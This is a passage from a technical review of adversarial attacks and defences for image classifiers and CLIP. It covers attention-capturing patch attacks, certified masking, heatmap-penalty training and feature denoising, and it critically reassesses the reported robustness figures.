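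Suppose there are 196 tiles and one extra token that collects evidence for the class. If a query matches all 197 keys equally well, each gets about 0.5% of the weight. If the attacker raises the score of one key by $s$, its weight becomes

$$\frac{e^{s}}{e^{s} + 196}.$$

At $s = 10$ this is 99.1%, so almost nothing from the rest of the picture gets through.

Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, explain why one key can attract nearly every query. In trained transformers, the queries tend to form one cluster and the keys another, some distance away. A key that moves into the queries' cluster becomes the best match for most of them. Training also makes the matrices that produce queries and keys amplify small differences. In the first layer of ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, training raised the largest amplification factor from 0.8 to 61.

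Ordinary PGD makes little use of this weakness. The output of an attention layer depends on the patch in two ways, through the attention weights and through the values. The softmax is usually so close to its limits that the gradient through the weights is about 20 times smaller, and PGD mostly follows the values. Lovisotto and colleagues therefore add a term that acts on the scores before the softmax:

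$$L_{\text{att}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{q_j \cdot k_{i^*}}{\sqrt d},$$

where $k_{i^*}$ is the key of the tile under the patch and the sum runs over all $n$ queries. The attacker maximises this together with the classification loss. A transformer computes attention many times over, in several layers and several parallel heads, and the attack combines them with a smooth maximum so that it can concentrate on those easiest to capture. A variant counts only the query of the class token, and the last column below comes from that variant.

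The table gives accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet pictures with a 16 × 16 patch in the top left corner. Momentum means that each step also uses the direction of earlier steps.

| Network | No attack | PGD | PGD with momentum | Momentum and attention term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.6% | 55.1% | 49.0% | Not applicable |
| ViT-B | 85.0% | 13.5% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| ViT-B, larger images | 86.4% | 31.2% | 13.2% | 1.9% |
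| DeiT-B | 82.0% | 36.0% | 16.8% | 13.1% |

The attention term strengthened the attack on all three transformers, but momentum alone accounted for more of the lost accuracy. For DeiT-B, momentum lowered accuracy by 19.2 percentage points, and the attention term lowered it by another 3.7. Placing the patch in a corner also makes the ResNet look more robust than it is. Gu and colleagues found that patches near the centre did the most harm to a small ResNet, while position made little difference to a transformer.

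*Patch-Fool* (2022) also attacks attention and likewise finds that transformers are more vulnerable to patches than convolutional networks are. Its loss uses the attention weights after the softmax, where gradients are small. When Lovisotto and colleagues tested that loss with their own optimiser and patch position, ViT-B still had 17.5% accuracy.

The strongest evidence that captured attention can cause errors comes from DETR, a transformer-based object detector. Lovisotto and colleagues placed a patch on less than 0.64% of the picture. They optimised the patch only to draw attention to one position in the first layer, without using the usual loss. In one version of DETR, the average detection score fell from 54.41 to 2.05, while an attack on the detector's output alone left it at 31.76. The detector also missed objects far from the patch.

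### Limiting how much weight one tile can get

If a patch does its damage by taking most of the weight, a defender can make the weights more even. Gu and colleagues do this with a temperature $T$ above 1:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{T\sqrt d}\right).$$

In the example above, $T = 2$ would cut the captured key's share from 99.1% to 43.1%. Gu and colleagues report that this smoothed attention makes transformers more robust to adversarial patches. *Defending against Adversarial Patches with Robust Self-Attention* (Mu and Wagner, 2021) proposes a defence that also changes the attention layer. A more direct option is to cap each weight, so that no tile contributes more than a fixed share, or to drop weights at random.

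Temperature scaling alone doesn't firmly limit the patch's share of attention. In the example, an attacker can restore the 99.1% share by raising the score by 20 instead of 10. A cap does limit the share, but the attacker still controls the value that the patch sends through what remains, and gets another chance in every layer. Random dropping makes each run different, so a fair test has to average gradients over many runs.

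How well a defence appears to work depends heavily on the attack used to test it. Gu and colleagues' attack runs for 10,000 steps and maximises only the ordinary classification loss, which was enough to draw attention to the patch in their experiments. Lovisotto and colleagues show that testing with such attacks can still overstate a transformer's accuracy, by as much as 18 percentage points for ViT-B on larger images. A defence that limits attention weights needs to be tested with an attack on the scores before the softmax, which it is supposed to protect.

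### Covering every possible position

Certified masking works without locating the patch. The defender assumes a maximum patch size and chooses a set of masks so that at least one covers the patch wherever it is. The classifier labels the picture once under each mask. When a mask fully covers the patch, the label is the same as for the clean picture under that mask. If the labels disagree, the defender tries second masks on each masked picture whose label is in the minority. A correct label stays the same, provided the classifier can still label the picture correctly with two areas masked, but a wrong label caused by the patch changes when a second mask covers the patch.

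*PatchCleanser* (2021) offers a certified defence for any image classifier. If the classifier gets the clean picture right under every pair of masks, no patch of the assumed size can change the final answer. This holds whatever the attacker knows, because the defence has no heatmap to manipulate. The main drawbacks are computing time (36 masks, for example, make 630 pairs) and the need for the classifier to recognise objects with parts missing.

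Chiang and colleagues also check every position, but without masks. They let each pixel under the patch take any value from 0 to 1 and calculate the lowest and highest values that each layer of the network could produce. The picture is safe if the true class's lowest possible score is at least as high as every other class's highest. A certificate has to cover all 784 possible positions of a 5 × 5 patch on a CIFAR-10 image. Training on all of them would be too slow, so they train on a small sample and run the full check only afterwards.

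A certified defence guarantees a minimum accuracy against every patch within its assumed limits, so its score can be much lower than one measured against a single attack. Chen and colleagues compared Jujutsu with PatchGuard, an earlier certified defence that limits how much of the picture each feature can draw on and masks the region with the most evidence for a class. On their ImageNet patches, PatchGuard guaranteed 11.70% accuracy, with a false positive rate of 44.67%, while Jujutsu scored 77.47% against one static attack.

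## Does holding the heatmap steady improve adversarial training?

Masks and purifiers act on an image after an attacker has altered it. A defender can also train the network so that attacks barely change its heatmap. Most methods of this kind add a penalty or an extra module to adversarial training. Adversarial training already gives a network much of its robustness, and the reported gains over it are usually a few percentage points. Several of these gains shrink or vanish under a stronger attack or against a better-trained baseline.

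### Two penalties on the heatmap

Wu and colleagues, who measured how far attacks move Grad-CAM heatmaps, turned their observations into two penalties. Their full loss is

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_c + \alpha L_r + \beta L_p ,$$

where $L_c$ is the classification loss.

The purpose of $L_r$ is to make the heatmap cover everything the prediction depends on. At each training step, the method marks every position where the map is above its own average and blanks out that area of the picture, giving $x^m = x \odot (1 - A(x))$. If the network still recognises a dog in what is left, the map has missed some of the evidence. The penalty therefore rewards a large change in the output, for both the clean image $x$ and the attacked image $x'$:

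$$L_r = -\|f(x) - f(x^m)\|_2 - \|f(x') - f(x'^m)\|_2 .$$

Bounding boxes around the objects would give a more direct target, but training sets generally lack them. The penalty as written also makes its mask with a hard threshold, whose derivative is zero almost everywhere, so training cannot adjust the mask directly. Training can only change the network's output on an image with a region removed, and the network might learn to react to the removal itself.

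The other penalty keeps the clean and attacked heatmaps alike:

$$L_p = \|g(x) - g(x')\|_1 .$$

On CIFAR-10, both weights worked best at about 0.01, and accuracy fell when either was large.

Wu and colleagues added the penalties to ordinary adversarial training and to logit pairing, a variant that penalises differences between the class scores of the clean and attacked versions of an image. The table shows their results for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The Carlini-Wagner attack used here stays within the per-pixel budget. It searches for a change that raises a wrong class's score above the true class's, whereas PGD raises the cross-entropy.

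| Test set and budget | Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD-100 | Carlini-Wagner, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial training | 83.36% | 63.28% | 44.72% | 35.79% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | With heatmap penalties | 83.62% | 64.98% | 48.49% | 39.64% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Logit pairing | 82.80% | 64.96% | 48.60% | 40.00% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Logit pairing with heatmap penalties | 80.50% | 65.97% | 51.99% | 42.34% |
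| ImageNet, 16/255 | Adversarial training | 55.37% | 9.49% | 0.0% | 0.28% |
| ImageNet, 16/255 | With heatmap penalties | 46.48% | 11.47% | 1.3% | 18.05% |
| ImageNet, 16/255 | Logit pairing | 50.68% | 9.94% | 9.94% | 3.93% |
| ImageNet, 16/255 | Logit pairing with heatmap penalties | 47.06% | 14.86% | 12.59% | 31.37% |

On CIFAR-10, the heatmap penalties raised accuracy by nearly four points under both PGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks, without lowering accuracy on clean images. But logit pairing, which does not use the heatmap, did slightly better. Combining the two added another two to three points under attack and lowered clean accuracy by about as much.

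### Why the lowest figure counts

The ImageNet results vary greatly with the attack. Under Carlini-Wagner, the penalties raised accuracy from 0.28% to 18.05%, which Wu and colleagues consider a great improvement. Under PGD, accuracy rose only from 0.0% to 1.3%. Clean accuracy fell by almost nine points.

Each attack's score is only an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, because a better attack might succeed where that one failed. The lowest score is therefore the tightest limit, as with the diffusion purifiers. For this network it is 1.3%, and the true figure may be lower because Carlini-Wagner may succeed on some images where PGD failed.

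The 18.05% accuracy under 100 steps of Carlini-Wagner is also suspect because FGSM, which takes a single step, left only 11.47% of the images correct. If both attacks used the same perturbation budget, the longer search should have found at least as many adversarial examples. That it found fewer is a common sign of gradient masking. With logit pairing added, the gap was wider, at 14.86% under FGSM and 31.37% under Carlini-Wagner.

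The adversarially trained baseline also failed, with slightly lower accuracy under PGD-100 than an undefended ResNet-50, which kept 0.33%. The ImageNet experiment therefore provides little evidence on whether heatmap penalties improve adversarial training that works.

Wu and colleagues cite AutoAttack but did not run it, and they did not report testing the trained networks with their own heatmap-moving attack. Their best evidence is the CIFAR-10 result under the Carlini-Wagner attack. The gain there was consistent, but the absolute scores are only upper limits on robust accuracy.

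### Keeping the scale of the map

A penalty on rescaled heatmaps can be zero even when the attack has changed the predicted label. Li and colleagues avoid this by comparing Grad-CAM maps for the true class without rescaling them to the range from 0 to 1. They add the squared distance between the maps for the clean and attacked images to the logit pairing loss.

Li and colleagues tested a wide ResNet on the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images at 8/255. Their method reached 52.95% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 45.87% for adversarial training and 46.28% for logit pairing alone. Under 30 steps of Carlini-Wagner, it reached 51.54%. The gain is larger than Wu and colleagues found, but neither group ran AutoAttack. Li and colleagues' loss also includes a term that shrinks both maps, which alone brings them closer together, and they did not measure that term's effect separately.

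If a defence compares maps for only the true class, an attacker can also get around it by raising the score of a rival class without changing the true-class map.

### Comparing the maps of two classes

Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*, close this gap by comparing the maps for both the true class $y$ and the wrong class $t$ that the attack reaches. Let $I_c(x)$ be the class activation map for class $c$, scaled so that its entries add up to the class score $S_c(x)$. Their measure of how far an attack moves the maps is

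$$D = \tfrac12\Big(\|I_y(x) - I_y(x')\|_1 + \|I_t(x) - I_t(x')\|_1\Big).$$

They prove that every successful attack satisfies

$$D \ \ge\ \tfrac12\big(S_y(x) - S_t(x)\big),$$

so the more clearly the network preferred the true class at the start, the more the maps must move.

The proof starts from the same bound as for integrated gradients, that a map must move at least as much as its total:

$$S_y(x) - S_y(x') \le \|I_y(x) - I_y(x')\|_1, \qquad S_t(x') - S_t(x) \le \|I_t(x) - I_t(x')\|_1 .$$

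Adding the two lines and regrouping the left side gives

$$\big[S_y(x) - S_t(x)\big] + \big[S_t(x') - S_y(x')\big] \le 2D .$$

Because the attack succeeded, the wrong class now scores at least as high as the true one. The second bracket is therefore zero or positive, and dropping it gives the result.

In the earlier 2 × 2 example, an attack flipped the label but left the rescaled maps identical. The class scores are averages over four cells, so the maps need dividing by 4. The true class's only non-zero value then falls by 0.5 and the rival's rises by 0.2, which gives $D = 0.35$. This is above the theorem's minimum of 0.25, which is half of the original gap of 0.5 between the scores.

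If training could keep $D$ below half of that gap for every change within the budget, no attack could succeed. In practice, training lowers $D$ only on the training images and only for the changes its search finds.

The theorem also does not justify preferring heatmaps to class scores, because its proof uses only each map's total, which is the class score. Limiting the change in the two scores would therefore give the same guarantee, and logit pairing already penalises that change. On a small CIFAR-10 network, the median of $D$ was 4.36 and the median lower bound was 3.54, so the maps typically changed only a little more than the minimum implied by the change in scores.

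The theorem does help explain why earlier attacks could change a label and still preserve a heatmap, since they had to preserve the map for only one class. Boopathy and colleagues built attacks that tried to limit how far the maps moved, measured on either one class or two. On CIFAR-10, giving the attacker a larger budget reduced the one-class measure about three times as much as the two-class measure.

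### Training with the two-class penalty

A defender does not know which wrong class an attacker will choose, so Boopathy and colleagues compare the maps for all the wrong classes, giving more weight to the classes to which the network assigns higher probability on the attacked image. Training minimises the ordinary loss on clean images plus 0.01 times the largest map distance that the search finds within the budget. Another version uses the classification loss to search for the attacked image, then penalises the map distance at that image.

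The table shows accuracy on 200 CIFAR-10 images under 200 steps of PGD. All the networks trained with budgets of up to 8/255.

| Training | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 10/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 72.0% | 48.5% | 17.0% | 8.5% |
| TRADES | 76.5% | 46.0% | 17.0% | 10.0% |
| Penalty on the true class's map only | 68.5% | 36.0% | 6.5% | 2.5% |
| Two-class penalty | 73.5% | 48.5% | 27.0% | 21.0% |
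| Two-class penalty with adversarial training | 66.5% | 51.0% | 32.0% | 28.0% |

Including the wrong classes raised accuracy at 8/255 from 6.5% to 27.0%, so a map penalty can give some robustness without any classification loss on attacked images. Leaving out that loss does not save compute, since each step still has to search for the worst change.

The advantage over adversarial training is less convincing because the baseline was weak. It kept 17.0% accuracy at 8/255, while the ResNet-9 that Wu and colleagues trained kept 44.72% under PGD-100. Boopathy and colleagues used a very small network, with 16 to 64 channels per layer. They also raised the training budget gradually from zero and reached 8/255 only at the end, so the baseline trained on few attacks at full strength.

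In their other tests, too, the penalty outperformed adversarial training mainly when the attack was stronger than the ones used in training. On handwritten digits, with a training budget of 0.3 of the brightness range, adversarial training scored 89.0% at that budget and the two-class penalty 79.0%. At 0.4, adversarial training scored 0% and the penalty 14.0%. On a reduced version of ImageNet, the penalty scored 28.0% at 8/255 and adversarial training 7.0%, but both networks had trained with less than a tenth of that budget. The penalty also lowered clean accuracy there from 79.0% to 66.0%.

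Boopathy and colleagues did not run AutoAttack but checked for signs of gradient masking. Accuracy fell, as it should, when the attack had a larger budget or took more steps.

### Reweighting the channels

In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing*, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2021) studied which channels carry the evidence for a class, rather than where that evidence lies in the image. In the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18, clean images of one class activated some of the 512 channels often and others rarely. Adversarial images activated the rarely used channels too. Adversarial training reduced this difference between clean and adversarial images but did not remove it.

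Their method, CAS, inserts a small module into the network:

1. The module averages each channel $f_k$ over the grid.
2. A linear classifier with weights $M_k^c$ uses these averages to make an early prediction.
3. The module multiplies every channel by its weight for one class, $\tilde f_k = M_k^c f_k$. In training this is the true class. At test time it is the class that the module predicted.
4. The remaining layers use the reweighted channels to make the final prediction.

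The products in step 3 are the class activation features of the small classifier. CAFD, the denoiser described earlier, is meant to restore such features from outside the network, whereas CAS makes them part of the network's computation. The training attack raises the losses of both the final prediction and the module, and the network then learns to reduce both.

The table gives results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, at the end of training.

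| Training | PGD-20 | Carlini-Wagner | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 46.50% | 48.97% | 41.90% |
| Adversarial training with CAS | 48.88% | 53.33% | 44.74% |
| TRADES | 52.80% | 50.90% | 47.46% |
| TRADES with CAS | 55.99% | 67.17% | 48.38% |

With TRADES, the gain was 16 points under Carlini-Wagner but less than one point under AutoAttack. At the best checkpoint, the AutoAttack gain was 0.8 points for adversarial training and 0.1 for TRADES. Bai and colleagues regard the AutoAttack results as proof of a real improvement, but these results also show that most of the Carlini-Wagner gain did not reflect real robustness.

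CAS looked even more robust under a query-based attack, which left it with 83.32% accuracy, close to its 86.79% on clean images. However, AutoAttack fooled the same kind of network on more than half of the images. The module seems to make the final output less useful for directing an attacker's search.

The reweighting does matter to the PGD result. When Bai and colleagues removed it but kept the extra classifier, accuracy under PGD-20 fell to 44.20%, lower than that of adversarial training without the module.

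### When the module picks the wrong class

At test time, CAS relies on its own early prediction. If that prediction is wrong, the module multiplies the channels by the wrong class's weights, which strengthens the evidence for that class. An attacker may therefore need to fool only the module.

Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *CIFS*, tested this by letting the attacker choose the weights given to the final prediction and to the modules. They measured the final prediction's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD-100.

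| Target of the attack on CAS | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Final prediction only | 88.24% |
| Final prediction and modules, with twice the weight on the modules | 50.62% |
| One module only | 43.22% |

The same ResNet-18 without CAS scored 44.72%, so the module made the network slightly less accurate under the most effective attack. The 88.24% accuracy under the attack on the final prediction is higher than the network's clean accuracy of 86.73%, so that attack was helping the classifier. An evaluator who ran only that attack would have reported almost perfect robustness.

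Bai and colleagues had seen a milder version of the same effect. In one of their tests, a margin-based attack reduced accuracy to 49.56% when it targeted the module and the final prediction together, and to 46.27% when it targeted the module alone.

Bai and colleagues found that CAS raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.8 points at the end of training, but Yan and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy from 44.00% to 42.70%. Yan's group trained their own networks and ran only two of AutoAttack's components, on 2,000 images. Either way, the effect is much smaller than the Carlini-Wagner results suggest.

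Yan and colleagues designed their method, CIFS, to cope better with a wrong early prediction. A small probe network predicts the class, and CIFS adds up the gradients of the probe's *two* highest class scores with respect to each channel. Up to a constant factor, this equals the sum of Grad-CAM's channel weights for those two classes. A softmax turns the sums into non-negative multipliers, so channels that count against both classes shrink towards zero.

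Using two classes helps because an attacked model often ranks the true class second. Under PGD-20, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 ranked the true class first for 46.62% of images and in the top two for 71.71%.

When CIFS used only the top class, an attack on the probe reduced the accuracy of both the probe and the final prediction to 47.24%. Yan and colleagues conclude that once the probe was wrong, the final prediction was wrong too. With two classes, the attack reduced the probe's accuracy to 48.72% and the final prediction's to 54.96%, so the later layers corrected some of the probe's errors. An attacker who adjusted the balance between the two losses reduced the final accuracy further, to 51.23%. Using three classes gave 49.91%, probably because the extra class added irrelevant channels.

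At the end of training, CIFS raised accuracy under PGD-100 from 44.72% to 48.70%, and under the reduced AutoAttack from 44.00% to 46.20%. But adversarial training overfits, so its robust accuracy on test images peaks and then declines while the training loss keeps falling. A fair comparison should therefore also include each run's best checkpoint.

| Network and training | Without CIFS | With CIFS |
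|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, last epoch | 44.72% | 48.70% |
| ResNet-18, best epoch | 49.47% | 49.76% |
| WideResNet-28-10, best epoch | 54.17% | 52.03% |
| ResNet-18 with TRADES | 48.83% | 43.65% |

All four rows show accuracy under PGD-100. At the best epoch, the gain for ResNet-18 almost disappears, and the larger network does worse with CIFS than without it. CIFS seems mainly to prevent the late decline, which a defender can also avoid by stopping training earlier. Yan and colleagues suggest that suppressing channels reduces the network's capacity, which would explain why the larger network does worse. CIFS also lowered robustness by five points when they combined it with TRADES.

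A later method, in *Improving robustness of convolutional neural networks using element-wise activation scaling* (2023), scales individual activations instead of whole channels.

### Denoising features inside the network

CAS and CIFS need a prediction to select which channels to keep. In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) instead smooth the features without reference to any class. They observed that attacked images activate a network's feature maps in regions with no relevant content, and they treated this activity as noise.

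Their denoising block replaces the features $z_i$ at each position with a weighted average over all positions:

$$\hat z_i = \frac{1}{C}\sum_j w(z_i, z_j)\, z_j ,$$

where $w$ is larger for positions with similar features and $C$ normalises the sum. Real patterns tend to recur across an object and survive the averaging, while isolated noise shrinks. In the best version, the weights come from a softmax, which makes this the same computation as self-attention in a transformer. A small convolution then mixes the channels, and the block adds the result to the original features so that useful detail isn't lost.

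The denoisers that failed in earlier sections sat in front of a classifier that was not itself robust. Here, the blocks and the classifier train together on attacks that pass through both.

Xie and colleagues tested a ResNet-152 on ImageNet with perturbations of up to 16/255. The table gives accuracy under PGD attacks that target a random wrong class. These attacks are easier to resist than untargeted ones, so the figures are not comparable with the 1.3% above.

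| Network | Clean | 10 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 62.32% | 52.5% | 39.2% |
| Adversarial training with four denoising blocks | 65.30% | 55.7% | 42.6% |

The gain of about three points held as the attack grew from 10 to 2,000 steps, and clean accuracy also rose by three points. The best earlier result under the 10-step attack was 27.9%, for logit pairing on a different network. Most of the progress therefore came from adversarial training itself, which Xie and colleagues ran on 128 GPUs with 30 attack steps per batch.

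They also checked whether the blocks helped only because they made the network bigger. Four ordinary residual blocks gave a smaller gain than four denoising blocks of any type, even ones that used a plain 3 × 3 average. Blocks with the denoising removed and only the small convolution left also gave a smaller gain. The convolution was still essential, because without it accuracy under a 100-step attack fell from 45.5% to 36.8%, below the plain network's accuracy under a 2,000-step attack.

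To separate the effect of the blocks from that of adversarial training, Xie and colleagues also trained networks on clean images only. The best type of block changed clean accuracy by 0.17 points, little more than the variation between repeated runs, which shows that the blocks' benefit is not a general improvement in image recognition. Xie and colleagues did not report how robust these networks were, so the experiment doesn't show whether the blocks resist attacks without adversarial training.

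Xie and colleagues published before AutoAttack existed, and their 2,000-step test, though unusually long, uses only one kind of attack. An entry based on their method won a 2018 competition that allowed perturbations of up to 32/255. It classified 50.6% of the images correctly under all 48 competing attacks, versus 40.8% for the runner-up, but the attackers could not see the network.

Some recent work uses similar training methods to improve the heatmaps themselves. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) combines adversarial training with smoothing of the feature maps to produce more reliable explanations. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) compares several training methods by how easily an attacker can change the attribution map. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training was particularly effective at making the map hard to change, even without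 a separate penalty on the map.

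## Does text-guided attention protect vision-language models?

Researchers have also applied heatmap penalties to CLIP, an image-text model whose heatmaps show where a picture matches a caption. Yu, Zhang and Xu (2024), in *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need*, call such a map text-guided attention and fine-tune CLIP to keep it stable under attack. Their method, TGA-ZSR, beat the best earlier method by almost ten percentage points under PGD, but by less than a tenth of a point under AutoAttack. Their ablation suggests that matching the maps of attacked images contributes little.

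### Robustness on unseen datasets

CLIP learned from 400 million pairs of images and texts. Its image encoder $f$ turns a picture into a vector, and its text encoder $g$ does the same for a caption such as "This is a photo of a dog". With one caption $t_j$ per class, the probability of class $j$ is

$$p_j(x) = \frac{\exp\big(\cos(f(x), g(t_j))/\tau\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big(\cos(f(x), g(t_k))/\tau\big)} .$$

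The cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The temperature $\tau$, which is 1/100 in the original CLIP, magnifies small differences. If an image has a similarity of 0.29 to the dog caption and 0.27 to the wolf caption, the probability of "dog" is about seven times that of "wolf".

CLIP can classify images from a dataset without training on it, because a new task needs only a new list of captions. This is called zero-shot classification. But CLIP is very easy to attack. Yu and colleagues tested it on 16 datasets, which include pets, satellite images and tissue slides. Its average accuracy was 64.42% on clean images and 0.09% under AutoAttack with a budget of 1/255.

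Defenders want zero-shot robustness, meaning accuracy under attack on datasets they did not train on. They usually fine-tune the image encoder on attacked images from one dataset, leave the text encoder unchanged, and then test the model on other datasets. Yu and colleagues trained on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

Training on so few classes makes CLIP less accurate on other classes. Plain adversarial fine-tuning lowered average clean accuracy to 43.36%. Two earlier methods try to prevent this by keeping the tuned model close to the original CLIP. PMG-AFT keeps its predictions close, while FARE keeps its image vectors close and uses no labels.

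### The two map penalties

TGA-ZSR ties the heatmaps to the original model instead. The CLIP version in these tests, ViT-B/32, cuts a 224 × 224 image into 49 squares and computes a vector for each. With $f_g(x)$ as the matrix of those vectors and $t$ as the correct class's caption, the map is

$$A(x) = f_g(x)\, g(t)^\top .$$

This gives each square a number that measures how well that part of the picture matches the caption. The method then enlarges and normalises this map of numbers.

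A frozen copy of the original CLIP supplies the reference map $A_0(x)$ for each clean image. The map of the model in training is $A_\theta$, and $x'$ is the attacked image. Averaged over the training images, the two penalties are

$$L_{AR} = \|A_\theta(x') - A_0(x)\|_2, \qquad L_{AMC} = \|A_\theta(x) - A_0(x)\|_2 .$$

The attacked-map penalty $L_{AR}$ is meant to undo the shift that an attack causes. The clean-map penalty $L_{AMC}$ is meant to preserve accuracy on ordinary images. The full loss is

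$$L_{CE} + \alpha L_{AR} + \beta L_{AMC},$$

where $L_{CE}$ is the classification loss on attacked images. The main experiments use $\alpha = 0.08$ and $\beta = 0.05$.

All the maps use the correct class's caption, so they do not shift just because the prediction has changed. But, as with ordinary classifiers, an attack can raise the similarity of a rival caption without changing the correct class's map, and only $L_{CE}$ acts on the rival captions. The map is also less directly tied to the prediction than a CAM, because CLIP's transformer predicts from a single summary vector and the map's 49 values need not average to the class score.

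### Results under PGD and AutoAttack

The table gives averages over Tiny-ImageNet and 15 other datasets at 1/255.

| Model | Clean | PGD-100 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 64.42% | 4.90% | 0.09% |
| Plain adversarial fine-tuning | 43.36% | 28.83% | 28.28% |
| FARE | 59.85% | 18.25% | 19.78% |
| PMG-AFT | 46.60% | 32.51% | 30.78% |
| TGA-ZSR | 56.44% | 42.09% | 30.86% |

TGA-ZSR leads PMG-AFT by 9.58 points under PGD-100 and by a similar margin under a Carlini-Wagner attack (40.50% versus 31.07%). Its lead under AutoAttack is only 0.08 points and comes entirely from Tiny-ImageNet, the training set. On the other 15 datasets, TGA-ZSR averages 29.6% and PMG-AFT 29.9%. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that "the improvement remains limited" against attacks such as AutoAttack.

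An 11-point drop in accuracy from PGD to AutoAttack is a common sign of gradient masking. Plain adversarial fine-tuning and PMG-AFT lose less than two points. Two competent attacks should mostly fail on the same images if the network is stable around those images. But if training has only made the gradient less useful for finding adversarial examples, PGD can fail where AutoAttack's more varied attacks still succeed.

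The gap does not prove gradient masking, because AutoAttack is also a better search. Here, PGD moved each colour value by the whole budget at every step. Starting from the original image, it could reach only three settings per value, so a network might resist it without having misleading gradients.

The two TGA-ZSR scores also come from different networks. Yu and colleagues lowered $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.009 for the AutoAttack test without giving a reason. In their sensitivity tests, lowering $\beta$ to 0.03 had cut accuracy under PGD-100 to 31.58%. The network they tested with AutoAttack would probably have scored about 31% or 32% under PGD-100, so there may have been almost no gap between its PGD-100 and AutoAttack scores. The network that scored 42.09% is the suspicious one, and they don't report its accuracy under AutoAttack. A poor AutoAttack result at the original weight would explain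 why they changed it.

### Which penalty does the work?

Yu and colleagues added the penalties one at a time, then varied the type of map and the way of comparing maps.

| Training loss | Clean | PGD-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Classification loss on attacked images | 44.97% | 29.45% |
| With attacked-map penalty | 49.96% | 31.71% |
| With both penalties | 56.48% | 41.96% |
| Both penalties, on Grad-CAM maps | 45.02% | 29.47% |
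| Both penalties, with cosine distance | 45.04% | 29.57% |
| Both penalties, with absolute differences | 45.05% | 29.54% |

The proposed mechanism is that attacks shift the model's attention and training restores it. However, the penalty that directly restores attention adds only 2.26 points under PGD-100, while the penalty that uses only clean images adds 10.25.

The clean-map penalty raised clean accuracy by 6.52 points, which explains part of that larger gain, because an image that the model gets wrong before any attack cannot count as robust. But this does not explain the result on Tiny-ImageNet, where accuracy under PGD-100 rose from 51.08% to 63.97% while clean accuracy hardly changed, from 76.71% to 76.85%.

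Gradient masking could produce this pattern. The two penalties might also work together, because if the clean and attacked maps both stay close to the original, they must stay close to each other. Testing the clean-map penalty alone would help to separate these explanations, but Yu and colleagues did not do this. Under AutoAttack, with the lower $\beta$, TGA-ZSR scored 49.45% on Tiny-ImageNet, slightly below the 50.48% for plain adversarial fine-tuning.

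The Grad-CAM result is also hard to interpret. Yu and colleagues describe its score of 29.47% as comparable to PMG-AFT and take this as support for the rest of their method. But the score without any map penalty is 29.45%, and the two scores differ by at most about 0.2 points on every dataset. The Grad-CAM penalty apparently had no effect, perhaps because weights chosen for text-guided maps were too small for it. Changing the distance measure had the same result. The experiment does not show that text guidance is better than a Grad-CAM penalty of suitable strength.

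The result also depends heavily on the exact weights. Raising $\alpha$ from 0.08 to 0.09 lowered accuracy under PGD-100 from 41.96% to 32.31%, although clean accuracy fell by less than two points. Chance is unlikely to explain the drop, because the average had a standard deviation of only 0.12 points over repeated runs at the chosen weights.

TGA-ZSR also lost most of its lead over PMG-AFT when Yu and colleagues trained on 100 ImageNet classes instead of Tiny-ImageNet. Under PGD-100, TGA-ZSR scored 24.74% and PMG-AFT 23.93%. One dataset of tissue slides accounts for the remaining difference, and clean accuracy on it was close to the 50% expected from guessing between two classes.

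### Retests on ImageNet

Three later papers each compared a new method with TGA-ZSR retrained on the full ImageNet training set. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen, 2025) introduced QT-AFT, *AGFT* (Cui, Guan and colleagues, 2026) introduced the method of that name, and *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Guan and Zhang, 2026) introduced TRAG. The table also includes TeCoA, the earliest of these fine-tuning methods, which trains on attacked images and class captions without constraining the model to stay close to the original.

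| Retest and budget | TeCoA | PMG-AFT | TGA-ZSR | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QT-AFT, 4/255 | 21.8% | 23.6% | 10.3% | 25.8% |
| AGFT, 1/255 | 37.01% | 40.09% | 39.90% | 42.81% |
| AGFT, 2/255 | 25.14% | 30.61% | 30.74% | 33.34% |
| AGFT, 4/255 | 13.22% | 5.18% | 19.82% | 21.25% |
| TRAG, 1/255 | 38.43% | 42.72% | 37.66% | 44.39% |
| TRAG, 2/255 | 26.33% | 31.99% | 29.32% | 35.09% |
| TRAG, 4/255 | 13.95% | 17.59% | 18.71% | 22.18% |

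All figures are averages under AutoAttack's versions of PGD. The tests left out AutoAttack's gradient-free attack, so gradient masking could still inflate some figures. The retests used different datasets and training settings, so only figures within the same row are comparable.

TGA-ZSR does no better than PMG-AFT at 1/255 and 2/255. It does better at 4/255 in two of the three retests, though PMG-AFT's 5.18% looks like the result of a failed training run, since its clean accuracy was also the lowest of the five methods. The new method comes first in every row. Its developers had more reason to tune it than to tune its rivals, but in the AGFT retest they also adjusted TGA-ZSR's learning rate, which raised TGA-ZSR's score.

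The AGFT retest also shows that TGA-ZSR does not always mask gradients. At 1/255 it scored 40.84% under PGD-20, 40.26% under Carlini-Wagner and 39.90% under AutoAttack, the smallest spread of the five methods. Its lead over PMG-AFT disappeared along with the gap between attacks.

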